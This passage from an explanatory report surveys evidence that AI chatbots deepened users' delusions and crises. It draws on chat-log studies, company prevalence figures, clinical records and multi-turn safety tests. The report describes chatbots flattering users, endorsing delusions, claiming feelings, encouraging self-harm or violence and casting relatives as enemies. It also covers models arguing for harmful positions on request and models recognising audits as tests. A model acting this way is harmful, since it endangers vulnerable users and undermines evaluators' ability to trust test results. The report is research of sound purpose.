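Almost all of these cases involved a single death. Searches of court filings and news coverage up to early December 2026 turned up no group suicide linked to a chatbot. In the nearest case, Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their Connecticut home in August 2025. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her, according to Fortune (2025). The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports claims that ChatGPT supported his belief that she was spying on him and convinced him he had a "divine purpose".

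This was a killing followed by a suicide, and nothing suggests that Adams shared her son's beliefs or agreed to die. But as in the groups, he had allegedly come to see a relative as an enemy with the help of a chatbot he trusted. Jonathan Gavalas also came to distrust his father, and he was armed when he went to meet the truck.

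## Chat logs, online communities and usage figures

A whole chat log includes the ordinary messages that the extracts in a lawsuit leave out. Moore and colleagues, based mainly at Stanford, analysed the logs of 19 people for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot reinforce each other's false beliefs.

### Nineteen people's conversations

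Between September 2025 and January 2026, the team ran an online survey for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. More logs came from the Human Line Project, a support group for such people, and journalists referred some participants after investigating the events in their chats. The researchers left out logs that were not in English, could not be easily processed or showed no sign of delusions, so all 19 logs in the study contain delusions.

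The 391,562 messages came from 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the longest had 5,067. Almost half of the messages came from two people's logs, so percentages of messages may largely describe those two people's conversations.

The researchers read samples of the logs and wrote 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do, such as claiming to have feelings. An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, then scored every message on the relevant codes, using the three previous messages as context. In a check of 560 labels, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time, but it tended to find too many matches. In 280 randomly chosen checks, it found 49 matches where people found 25, so the study's percentages may be considerably too high for some codes.

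The chatbots, mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o, were sycophantic towards these users in more than 70% of their messages according to the study's chart, or more than 80% according to its introduction. Both totals include restating what the user had just said (36.3% of messages), which good listeners also do. It is more worrying that the chatbots ascribed grand importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of messages. In 21.2%, they claimed or implied that they were conscious or had feelings, and this happened at least once in 18 of the 19 logs.

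Several conversations started with something ordinary. One person wanted career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another was writing a screenplay and fell in love with one of the characters. A third showed the chatbot articles and comments from people they knew, as evidence that it was not conscious. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. This gave the user a reason to distrust outsiders. Marshall Applewhite had similarly warned his viewers not to ask their friends about his message, though unlike the chatbot, he had followers to protect.

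Conversations continued for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within three messages. These behaviours may well keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed are more likely both to flirt and to stay, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

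Researchers checked by hand every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. After suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the person's feelings 66.2% of the time and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% of these cases, or about seven.

The responses to violent thoughts were worse. The chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. They encouraged it in 33.3% according to the chart and the introduction, but in 17% according to the results section. The 17% may be an error, since it nearly matches the figure for discouragement. Either way, the chatbots handled threats to other people badly, which is relevant because most of the historical group suicides also included killings.

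A self-selected sample like this one can prove that these exchanges happen and show what is said in them, but not how common they are. It also can't show which features make a conversation dangerous, because it has no comparison group of unharmed users. A contented user of the same chatbot might have received just as much flattery. Research on the groups has the same problem when it covers only those in which people died. Moore and colleagues warn that their codes can't distinguish a delusional log from a harmless one.

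### Who influences whom

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from the same 19 people to ask whether the chatbots were only echoing their users. By their count, chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of messages and users in 15.3%. In their statistical model, a delusional message from either the user or the chatbot can make later ones from both more likely, and this effect fades at a steady rate.

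A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but half of that effect was gone within half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted nearly twice as long. At full strength, one delusional message from the chatbot would raise a user's chance of writing something delusional from 5%, roughly the model's starting point, to about 15%.

The chatbot's influence on its own later messages was the largest in total. Because its replies build on the conversation so far, a chatbot that has endorsed an idea is likely to endorse it again. Starting a new chat might break the pattern, unless the software's memory carries the idea over.

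The model fitted the logs much worse when the researchers removed the chatbot's effect on the user. This is good evidence that the chatbots were not only echoing users, but it does not prove cause. The method tests whether one side's messages help predict the other's. Something outside the chat, such as several nights without sleep, could make a user's messages more delusional while the chatbot is also going along with the story.

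### How common the signs are

AI companies can search far more conversations than outside researchers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis in a given week. Anthropic published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025.

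| Company | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users |
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users |
| OpenAI | Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% of weekly users |
| Anthropic | Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% of conversations |
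| Anthropic | Signs that a distorted view had taken hold | 0.048% of conversations |
| Anthropic | Severe vulnerability in the user | About 0.3% of conversations |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. From that figure, The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million showed signs of suicidal planning. The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added. OpenAI's estimates are now over a year old, and its models and audience have changed since.

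These rates measure how often something occurs, not how much harm it causes. A man who was suicidal before he used ChatGPT counts in the 0.15% if he writes about it there, even if the reply helps him. Suicidal thoughts are also common without chatbots. In 2023, 12.8 million American adults, about 5%, seriously considered suicide. A yearly survey and a weekly count of messages aren't directly comparable, but the 0.15% doesn't suggest that ChatGPT users are more suicidal than other people.

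Rare events are also hard to count. Suppose 1,000 people in a million show signs of a crisis, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It will flag 900 people correctly and 999 wrongly, so the company would report almost twice the true number. OpenAI acknowledges this problem, and says its clinical experts agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable. A detector can also miss people who describe their plans indirectly.

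Anthropic's study examined whether a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. A model rated each conversation for these risks. The "severe" level for false beliefs covers both conversations in which Claude confirmed a delusion and those in which it made up information, so the 0.076% of conversations rated severe is not a rate of delusion. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of at least one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

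Some of the worst conversations resembled the Stanford logs. Claude confirmed claims that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were persecuting the user, or that the user was a prophet or a god. It usually agreed with what the user already believed, and less often invented new claims. Most of these users were looking for confirmation. In feedback data, people rated conversations with moderate or severe risks more favorably than usual, and training could amplify this preference.

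The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. They consider the resulting 0.048% a lower bound, because people who act on bad advice may never come back to say so. The figure could also overstate Claude's part, since some of the users it counts may have acted anyway. The team could only analyse single conversations, so it would have missed beliefs that built up over weeks of separate chats.

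### Patients with psychosis

Hospital records can add a diagnosis, which the companies don't have. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* reports a search of records from December 2022 to April 2026 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, which found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way. Raters judged that 28 had "AI psychosis", a loose label and not a recognised diagnosis. Another 17 had used AI without apparent effect. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes didn't show that they had ever talked to an AI.

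The last group matters because people with psychosis have long built delusions around new technology, including radio and television, so a delusion about ChatGPT doesn't show that ChatGPT caused it. Among the patients with "AI psychosis", the raters most often (64.3%) judged that the chatbot had amplified an existing condition. But 60.7% were having their first psychotic episode, a significantly larger share than in the other two groups. Either chatbots are especially risky for people in the early stages of psychosis, or those people are especially likely to use them.

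Most of the cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. This fits the view that a more sycophantic model did more damage, but many more people were using chatbots by then, and doctors had begun to ask about them. The same caveat applies to the Danish study of psychiatric records, in which mentions of chatbots rose over time. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, says in Aarhus University's *New research* that greater awareness among staff probably explains part of the rise. He still thinks the 38 patients identified in the study are the "tip of the iceberg".

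### Spiralism

Some people who believe that their chatbot has woken up go looking for others who believe the same. The fullest description of these communities is *The Rise of Parasitic AI* by the blogger Adele Lopez (2025), who reports reading hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on the discussion site Reddit. Lopez found almost nothing of this kind from before January 2025. In early April, many users of GPT-4o began to report that a conscious persona had emerged in their chats. Lopez suspects that an update in late March was the cause, and some users credited the new memory feature.

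Typically, the user introduces the persona on Reddit and calls the two of them a "dyad". The user gradually stops posting about other interests, and the chatbot writes more and more of what appears under the user's name. The pair then start a project, which may be a manifesto, a campaign for AI rights or a new forum. Some share "seeds", short texts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. The personas write a lot about spirals, so people call the loose set of beliefs spiralism.

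Lopez calls most of these personas parasitic because they reinforce false beliefs and get their users to spread them, though she says a parasite needs no intention. The spread may simply result from people sharing the texts that give the most striking results, as they did with chain letters. A follow-up post, *Persona Parasitology*, makes a testable prediction based on the parasite idea, that personas that get people to post a lot in public should be more harmful than those that people talk to in private. The deaths described in the lawsuits seem to count against this, since most of those conversations were private, but there are too few lawsuits to settle it.

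Most of the people Lopez followed were not psychotic, and she thinks a fair number came to no harm. She says the effects ranged from preventing suicide to causing it. The strongest predictors seemed to be the use of psychedelics or heavy use of cannabis, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. She inferred all this from what people chose to post, without interviews or a formal count, so her timeline is more reliable than her list of predictors.

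In some ways spiralism resembles the historical groups in their early years. It has a private vocabulary and a mission, and it gives believers a special role. In a reply to readers, Lopez says most believers feel hopeful, and lucky to be early participants in a new era. When ordinary forums remove their posts, some believers set up their own, where they meet fewer sceptics. The vocabulary, like the Solar Temple's "transit", is vague enough for each person to give it their own meaning. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* quotes a description of it as "atmospheric texture".

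But the differences seem more important. Spiralists have no common leader who can call a meeting or set a date. They don't live together or hand over their wages, and no fellow members are nearby to report their doubts. Someone who loses interest can stop posting. Each person is attached mainly to their own chatbot persona, and these personas may not agree with each other. A commentary from World Ecology (2026) argues that chatbots are splitting communities of belief into ever smaller units. If so, they may produce many isolated pairs of one user and one chatbot, and few groups that could act together.

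Hopefulness offers little protection, however, since Heaven's Gate students also seemed excited in their farewell videos. The group was a loose movement until its leaders gathered their followers in 1976. A charismatic person could presumably try to gather spiralists in a similar way, since they already share a vocabulary and know where to find one another.

Losing their chatbot can also distress these users. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of Reddit communities for AI companions, describes users' posts about grief and betrayal after a companion changed. In the Stanford logs, several people feared that a company would erase their chatbot, and devised rituals to preserve it or to check that it was still the same one. One man came to believe that OpenAI had killed his AI girlfriend, and talked of killing its staff in return. Jim Jones described a similar kind of imagined enemy to his followers,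 but this man came to believe in one without a leader or a group.

### Turning to a chatbot in a crisis

Some people in distress feel able to ask only a chatbot for help. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis and interviewed 16 mental health experts. Many of the 53 had turned to a chatbot because they could not reach a professional or did not want to burden friends and family. The researchers regard turning to a chatbot as seeking help, which suggests the person is willing to take some positive step.

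The experts stressed that contact with other people is essential in a crisis. Ajmani and colleagues therefore recommend that a chatbot reduce the immediate danger and make the person more ready to contact someone, without becoming a substitute for other people. This would counter isolation, which the chatbots in several of the lawsuits allegedly deepened.

The team recruited through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a charity, so the respondents had survived and were still in touch with a source of support. The survey is therefore as selective as the Stanford study, but in the opposite direction. The Danish records are less one-sided. They include 38 patients with possible harm and 32 who used chatbots in ways that seemed good for their mental health, such as to understand their symptoms. Neither source can show how many suicides chatbots have prevented.

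### Drawn in by a crisis, or made worse

People who are already unwell seem to use chatbots more often. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux surveyed about a thousand Americans aged 18 to 25. Those who scored high on a screening test for psychosis risk were no more likely than others to have tried a chatbot. But among those who had, 22% of the high scorers used one several times a day, compared with 10% of the rest. The high scorers were also more likely to use it for emotional support and to think of it as a friend or therapist.

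Published estimates of how many people use chatbots for their mental health range from roughly 25% to 50%, according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*. With that much use, a large share of people who reach a crisis will have talked to a chatbot beforehand, whether or not it harmed them. However, the survey of young Americans took place at a single point in time, so it can't rule out that heavy use worsened some people's symptoms.

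The evidence that chatbots make crises worse is thinner but more direct. It includes the two-way influence in the Stanford logs, the Vanderbilt raters' judgements and the controlled experiments in which flattery made people more certain they were right. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review, correctly concludes that the clinical evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. They still seem likely to worsen it for some people, because constant agreement is close to the opposite of what a therapist would offer someone with a growing delusion.

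Both readings can be true of the same person, as in the reports about mania. An illness may explain why someone used a chatbot so heavily, but a better reply could still have changed what happened next.

To separate the two, researchers need to know whether symptoms or heavy chatbot use came first. If symptoms usually appear in medical records before heavy use begins, chatbots are probably not starting many of these illnesses, though they could still be prolonging them. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues at Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their history and treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Such a study would also need a comparison group of similar patients who rarely use chatbots.

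Companies could learn more by staggering their own updates at random. Suppose OpenAI randomly chose two groups of ten million users and gave one group a new model a month before the other. At the 2025 rate, about 7,000 people in each group would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 240 people, so a 5% difference, or 350 people, would stand out. The groups would be alike at the start, so existing differences between users could not explain the gap.

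The comparison would need a better measure than the chats themselves, such as hospital admissions, because a more agreeable model may only encourage people to say more about beliefs they already hold. Linking admissions to chat accounts would require users' consent and careful protection of their privacy. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers. Those records would help only if they came with comparable records from users who stayed well.

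## What tests of chatbots have found

Tests let researchers send the same messages to many chatbots and compare the replies, which records of real conversations don't allow. Early tests of how chatbots handle a mental health crisis mostly scored one reply to one message. Multi-turn tests score a chatbot over a whole conversation, which is closer to how the harm in the lawsuits allegedly developed.

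### How a multi-turn test works

To test a chatbot, researchers need a user for it to talk to. In the simplest design, they write the user's lines in advance, so every chatbot gets the same messages, but the user can't react to its replies. A second AI model can instead play the user from a character description. It reacts to what the chatbot writes, though perhaps not as a real person would. Researchers can also replay a real conversation up to some point and have the tested model write the next reply. The user's messages are then authentic, but the person who wrote them was answering a different chatbot.

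The researchers also need a scoring guide that defines each behaviour, and graders to apply it. People grade slowly, so an AI model usually does most of the grading and people check a sample. High agreement between graders can mislead when a behaviour is rare. Two graders who each mark 5% of replies at random will agree on about 90% of them. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when graders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

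### After the user says no

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measured referral persistence, the number of times a chatbot keeps recommending human help after the user has declined it. A scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts at one of three levels of severity, then declined each recommendation of outside help, up to ten times. Once the chatbot stopped recommending help, or after the tenth refusal, the user changed the subject to medieval history. The team ran 150 of these conversations with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies, 2,550 in all.

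In 99.7% of conversations, the chatbot recommended help in its first reply, nearly always naming a specific service. The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending help after the user refused it. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 continued through 0.01 refusals and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations.

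A test of first replies would have given all 17 almost the same excellent score. Yet people often refuse help. Nepal and colleagues point out that most people who see a crisis line while searching online about suicide don't call it, and that the most unwell people are often the most reluctant to get help.

| Chatbot | Still recommending help after ten refusals | Recommended help again after the change of subject | Asked about safety while the user was refusing | Asked about safety after the change of subject |
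|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 89.3% | 97.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 54.7% | 99.2% | 53.9% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0% | 34.0% | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 1.3% | 83.5% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 76.0% | 100% | 22.7% |

The first two columns are shares of conversations, and the last two are shares of replies. Low persistence doesn't always mean neglect. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped the referral almost at once, but kept asking whether the user was safe and usually recommended help again later. Gemini 3.7 Flash never dropped it, but rarely asked about safety.

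More worryingly, the chatbots that gave up sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80 across the 17). The scripted user had been saying that nobody else would understand, and a chatbot that accepts the role of only confidant could deepen the kind of social isolation that mattered in the groups. This result is less secure than the persistence scores because AI graders disagreed about what counts. On one sample of replies, the study's main grader flagged this behaviour in 35% and another model in 14.5%. By contrast, the two models that judged whether a reply contained a referral agreed 98.6% of the time.

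Severity made surprisingly little difference to how long the chatbots held out. They lasted an average of 3.0 refusals when the user passively wished to be dead and 4.3 when the user intended to act. But they were much more likely to return to the referral after a statement of intent (68% of conversations) than after a passive wish (40%).

In all five product lines where the team could compare two versions, the newer version persisted less. Most of the evidence for a real decline comes from OpenAI's two lines, where persistence fell by about half. Persistence was already near zero in both Claude lines, and the small drop in Gemini Flash shrinks when conversations that ended in a blank reply are excluded. Still, the five comparisons don't support the assumption that a newer model will persist more.

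### Whether more reminders would help

Someone who has turned down four referrals may find a fifth cold and close the chat, so a high persistence score could be a bad sign. The evidence is indirect. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, found that refusals of requests related to self-harm were the most compassionate of any category, but about 40% still took a negative or judgmental stance. Clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgmental response, since people with suicidal thoughts often already feel ashamed. But the study classified the models' wording and didn't measure how users felt. It also examined refusals to answer, which are different from suggestions to call someone.

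Repeating a phone number also does nothing about the obstacles that people in the crisis survey described, such as not wanting to burden their families. Courses that teach ordinary people to help someone who is suicidal recommend finding out what is stopping the person from getting help. Chatbots urged the user to seek help in 8,818 replies, but asked what was stopping the user in only 173 of them (2%).

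Nepal and colleagues leave open how many times a chatbot should repeat its advice. Giving up after one refusal seems hard to defend, but persisting until the tenth isn't obviously right either. To find out, researchers would have to randomly vary the chatbot's replies and track which users then contacted another person.

### Fifty pushes

A model that holds firm against each push from a user 98% of the time would do very well in a test of single replies. But if the pushes are independent, its chance of holding firm through 50 of them is 0.98^50, or about 36%. To have a 90% chance of getting through all 50, it would need to hold firm against each push about 99.8% of the time.

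The audit's figures allow a rough check of this model. GPT-5.6 Luna lasted through 8.17 refusals on average. A constant chance of about 96% of continuing after each refusal would produce that average, and 69% of its conversations would then last through all ten. The actual figure was 66%, so the model fits this chatbot quite well. It doesn't fit the 17 chatbots taken together. A constant chance of 80% would produce their overall average of about 3.5 refusals, but only 10% of conversations would then last through all ten, and 27% did. The overall average describes few of the chatbots, because some almost never stopped and others stopped at once.

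Pushes within one conversation may not be independent either, because a chatbot's replies build on what it has already written. A model that has refused twenty times may keep refusing, in which case 36% is too low. Or a long conversation may make it more likely to give in. If the chance of refusing each push fell to 0.96 for the last 25, the model would refuse all 50 only about 22% of the time. Real users also change their approach when one fails, and they may find one that works.

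### Replaying real delusional conversations

There is some evidence that long conversations weaken a model's safeguards. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from the chat logs of 18 people in the Stanford study of delusional spirals. The researchers picked 589 stretches of conversation, mostly about 20 messages long, in which the original chatbot had shown at least one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. Sixteen newer and older models then each answered the user's messages one at a time. The researchers scored each answer and then discarded it, so the next message always followed the real conversation.

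| Source of the replies | Endorsed a delusion | Discouraged self-harm | Facilitated self-harm | Discouraged violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original chatbots | 85.4% | 28.0% | 7.0% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7% | 30.0% | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% | 0% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% | 0% | 14.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% | 7.0% | 20.6% |
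| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 5.7% | 0% | 3.6% |

Each percentage covers only the stretches chosen for that behaviour. GPT-5.4 did far better than GPT-4o, which suggests that developers can reduce these behaviours. But newer and larger models weren't reliably better. Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed delusions more often than its smaller version, and setting GPT-5.4 to reason for longer made no clear difference. Qwen3.5-9B seldom endorsed a delusion, yet it almost never discouraged self-harm, so a model that scores low for harmful behaviour may still fail to intervene.

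The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 more of the earlier conversation. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm when the user was suicidal rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The extra messages contained more bad examples to copy, but that was only part of the cause. After the team adjusted for how often the behaviour had already appeared, another 100 messages still raised the share of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and lowered the share that discouraged harm by about 4. A 20-message test will therefore probably make a model look safer than it is for someone who has been chatting all night.

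Written reasoning from a larger Qwen model suggests one way this can go wrong. The model often treated the conversation as fiction and therefore harmless. In one case, it reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense but could be alive within the story, a distinction that a user who believes the story would not see.

The gap between the original replies and the rerun of GPT-4o is hard to interpret. The researchers chose the stretches of conversation because of how the original chatbot had behaved, so almost any second attempt would look better. ChatGPT may also have used memory or hidden instructions that the test left out, in which case the test understates the risk. But the test may overstate the risk for some models, because they had to continue from another chatbot's replies and might never have let a conversation get that far. The grading is only moderately reliable.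 In earlier checks, the AI grader, GPT-5.1, matched the majority of human graders on about 80% of items, with a kappa of 0.51.

### The same model in two places

Most tests reach a model through its API, a connection meant for software, but most people use an app or a website. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the API with the website in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. In October 2025 they ran 56 conversations with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, half through the API and half by pasting messages into the ChatGPT website. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who would follow the chatbot into delusion but wouldn't steer the conversation there. The conversations lasted 20 turns and began with topics such as conspiracy theories or signs of mania.

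Two research assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, including flattery and reinforcing delusions, and four protective ones, including pushing back and recommending help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The scores below are average totals per reply.

| Model and access | Harmful behaviour | Protective behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
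| ChatGPT-4o, website | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| ChatGPT-5, website | 2.26 | 3.22 |

ChatGPT-4o did worse through the API than on the website, while ChatGPT-5 did slightly better, so researchers can't correct for the difference with a simple adjustment. OpenAI describes these API versions as matching the ones in ChatGPT. The referral-persistence audit also used the API, so its results may not hold for the apps that people in distress use.

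On the website, the two models recommended help about equally often on average, but ChatGPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and less often after that, while ChatGPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. ChatGPT-5's pattern seems safer, since a user's beliefs may be getting worse. Still, ChatGPT-5 responded as if nothing were strange when one simulated user, after agreeing to call a crisis line, kept chatting while reporting being in an ambulance and at the hospital.

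Kirgis and colleagues compared their October API results for ChatGPT-5 with tests of the same connection in August. Harmful behaviour outweighed protective behaviour by about ten to one in August, but protective behaviour was well ahead by October. OpenAI had evidently changed something without changing the model's name, so a test result may describe a model that is no longer available.

The two human graders often disagreed. Their scores for individual behaviours had a correlation of only 0.41, and for harmful advice it was 0.09, which is almost no agreement. They agreed much more on whether a reply recommended help (0.68). GPT-5 graded the same replies and agreed with each person more than the two agreed with each other. The main results were the same whichever grader the researchers used, which supports the large differences between models but not the small ones.

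### Attempts to persuade people of harmful things

Those tests measure how a model responds to a user who is already in trouble. Others record whether a model tries to persuade someone when told to. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) introduced the best-known of these, the Attempt to Persuade Eval. One model argues for a statement, a second plays the person being persuaded, and a third judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. According to *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, the 600 topics range from trivial opinions about food to clearly harmful acts.

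Publicly available versions of many models complied with harmful requests. FAR.AI told the developers, and *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that later models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made far fewer attempts at harmful persuasion. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had improved and almost never complied on extreme topics such as radicalisation. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to argue for nearly anything the researchers asked, without any special tricks to get past its safeguards, which was a step backwards after Google's earlier improvement.

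Models that anyone can download may attempt persuasion even more often. In a small replication, *reproducing farais study on llms*, Begmuratov tested four of them on 100 conspiracy theories and found attempts in 85% to 100% of cases. Safety training also worked less well in Uzbek for the smaller models.

These tests are most relevant to cases where someone deliberately uses a chatbot to manipulate others, as a group's leader might. They are less relevant to the lawsuits, which don't allege that anyone told the chatbot to persuade the user. A model could refuse every request in the Attempt to Persuade Eval and still come to agree with a suicidal user over several weeks.

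A good result in one setting may also be a poor guide to results in another. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models in 13,590 scenarios across six settings, from negotiations to office-style tasks. They ranked the models by how often they manipulated, and the average correlation between the rankings in different settings was 0.055, close to zero. These rankings don't measure whether people change their minds. Akbulut and colleagues found that more manipulation doesn't reliably mean more influence, so counting attempts can't replace a trial with human participants.

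### What companies have to test

Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Nepal and colleagues note that neither the laws nor existing frameworks for testing chatbots specify what should happen when the user refuses. Under these laws and frameworks, a chatbot that gives a phone number once and then drops the matter could be rated as highly for how it responds to a refusal as one that handles it carefully.

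The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban itself doesn't prescribe a test, but companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess their most capable models for harmful manipulation.

Google has tested for manipulation under its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy for managing severe risks. Akbulut and colleagues describe the methods behind the Gemini 3 Pro results. They add that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI mention manipulation or related ideas in documents they publish with their models, but this does not commit them to testing for it. Yet Gemini 3 Pro complied readily in the FAR.AI tests, so a company can study manipulation carefully and still release a model that will attempt it on request.

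### Models that suspect a test

Some tests contain odd details that a capable model could notice and that may reveal that the user is simulated. In the persistence audit, a person who had just disclosed suicidal thoughts then made a fixed series of remarks about medieval history, whatever the chatbot said. In DelusionEval, privacy software replaced real names with invented full names, some with professional titles, which looked out of place in a casual chat.

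In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the blogger cheema reports Anthropic's finding that in 43% of safety-audit conversations, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice it made. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 32%. These were general audits, not mental health tests. The blogger objects that Anthropic says little about whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

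It may also become harder to test how chatbots behave. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. If a model classes a conversation as a likely test, it might respond more cautiously than usual, which would make the results in this section too favourable. It might also continue the story because it treats the conversation as one in which no real person is at risk.

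## Which dynamics could carry over, and the warning signs to test for

Existing tests mostly score flattery, delusions and referrals to outside help. A test based on the groups' history would also record whether a chatbot gives death a new name, promises a reunion or treats a worried relative as an enemy. Researchers can look for most of these signs in the chatbot's replies, which are the part of the conversation a company can change.

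### Starting a move or following one

A chatbot can go along with a user's harmful idea or introduce one. Going along with it mainly endangers people who already have such an idea, but introducing one could also harm someone who came for help with homework.

Many cases fall in between. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (Roine, Refsum and Rettberg, 2026) compares chatbots to improvising actors, who accept whatever a partner offers and add to it. Actors also create tension by resisting each other, but chatbots mostly agree. A user might supply the word "journey", and the chatbot might add a destination and a date. A useful score would therefore record whether the model questioned, adopted or extended the user's idea, or introduced an idea itself.

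In Anthropic's study, Claude more often followed users than led them. Mehta and colleagues found that in the Stanford logs, users tended to set off a rise in delusional talk and the chatbots kept it going. A test that recorded only who started it would miss most of what the chatbots contributed.

To tell whether a chatbot introduced a euphemism for death or repeated the user's, researchers could run each scenario twice, once with a simulated user who uses the euphemism and once with an equally distressed user who doesn't. If it still appears in the second run, the chatbot introduced it. In real logs, they would also have to search earlier sessions, because a chatbot's memory can carry a user's phrase into a new chat, where it looks like the chatbot's own.

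| Dynamic | Sign that the chatbot is following | Sign that the chatbot is starting it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming death | Repeats the user's euphemism without asking what it means | Introduces a new name for death | Mostly allegations in lawsuits |
| Destination or reunion | Agrees that someone will be waiting | Promises this unasked, or offers itself | Allegations, a widow's account and one similar clinical case |
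| Isolation | Approves of the user's withdrawal from people | Advises secrecy, or casts relatives as threats | Experiments and logs for mild forms, allegations for severe ones |
| Special mission | Confirms that the user has been chosen | Assigns the mission | Common in the Stanford logs |
| Escalating commitment | Helps with each larger step | Asks for larger steps, or invokes past promises | Experiments with instructed models, and allegations |
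| Rehearsal and deadlines | Treats the user's date as settled | Sets a date or starts a countdown | Mostly allegations |
| Removal of dissent | Drops its objection when the user resists | Tells the user to ignore critics or evidence | Repeated tests and logs |

### New names and promised reunions

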